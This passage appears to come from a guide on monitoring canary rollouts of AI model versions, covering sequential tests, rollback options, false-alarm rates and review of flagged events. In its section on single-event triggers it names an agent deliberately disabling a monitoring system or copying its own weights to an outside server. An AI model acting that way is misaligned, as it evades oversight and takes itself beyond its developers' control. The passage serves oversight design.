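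*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing all canary criteria before deployment and setting the canary's size, duration and rollback authority according to the risk of the change. An alarm does not always require a full rollback. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other responses, including human review, switching to a fallback and suspending a single feature.

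### Behaviors for which one event is enough

*PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that a single occurrence of some behaviors can cause harm. If an agent deliberately disables a monitoring system or copies its own weights to an outside server, the developer should pause the rollout after one confirmed event rather than wait for E to reach 20. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* allows such fixed operational limits alongside sequential tests.

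This rule can stop a version that is no worse than the old one, so it does not control false alarms in the statistical sense. Suppose both versions show the behavior once per 100 million turns. On the invented service, the rule would have about a 10% chance of stopping a 1% canary within ten days and about a 39% chance of stopping a 50% release on its first day. Rolling back would not help, because the old version has the same fault. After the pause, the developer should therefore look for the behavior in the old version's logs and replay the triggering conversation many times through both versions.

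An unreviewed flag can't trigger the pause unless the grader is extremely precise. With 10 false positives per million turns, a 1% canary on this service would raise about 10 false flags a day. Reviewers would have to check each flag within minutes or hours, and the developer could suspend the affected account or tool in the meantime. The plan should name who can confirm an event and who can restart the rollout. It should also state what must happen before the restart, such as a fix that prevents the behavior when the developer replays the conversation.
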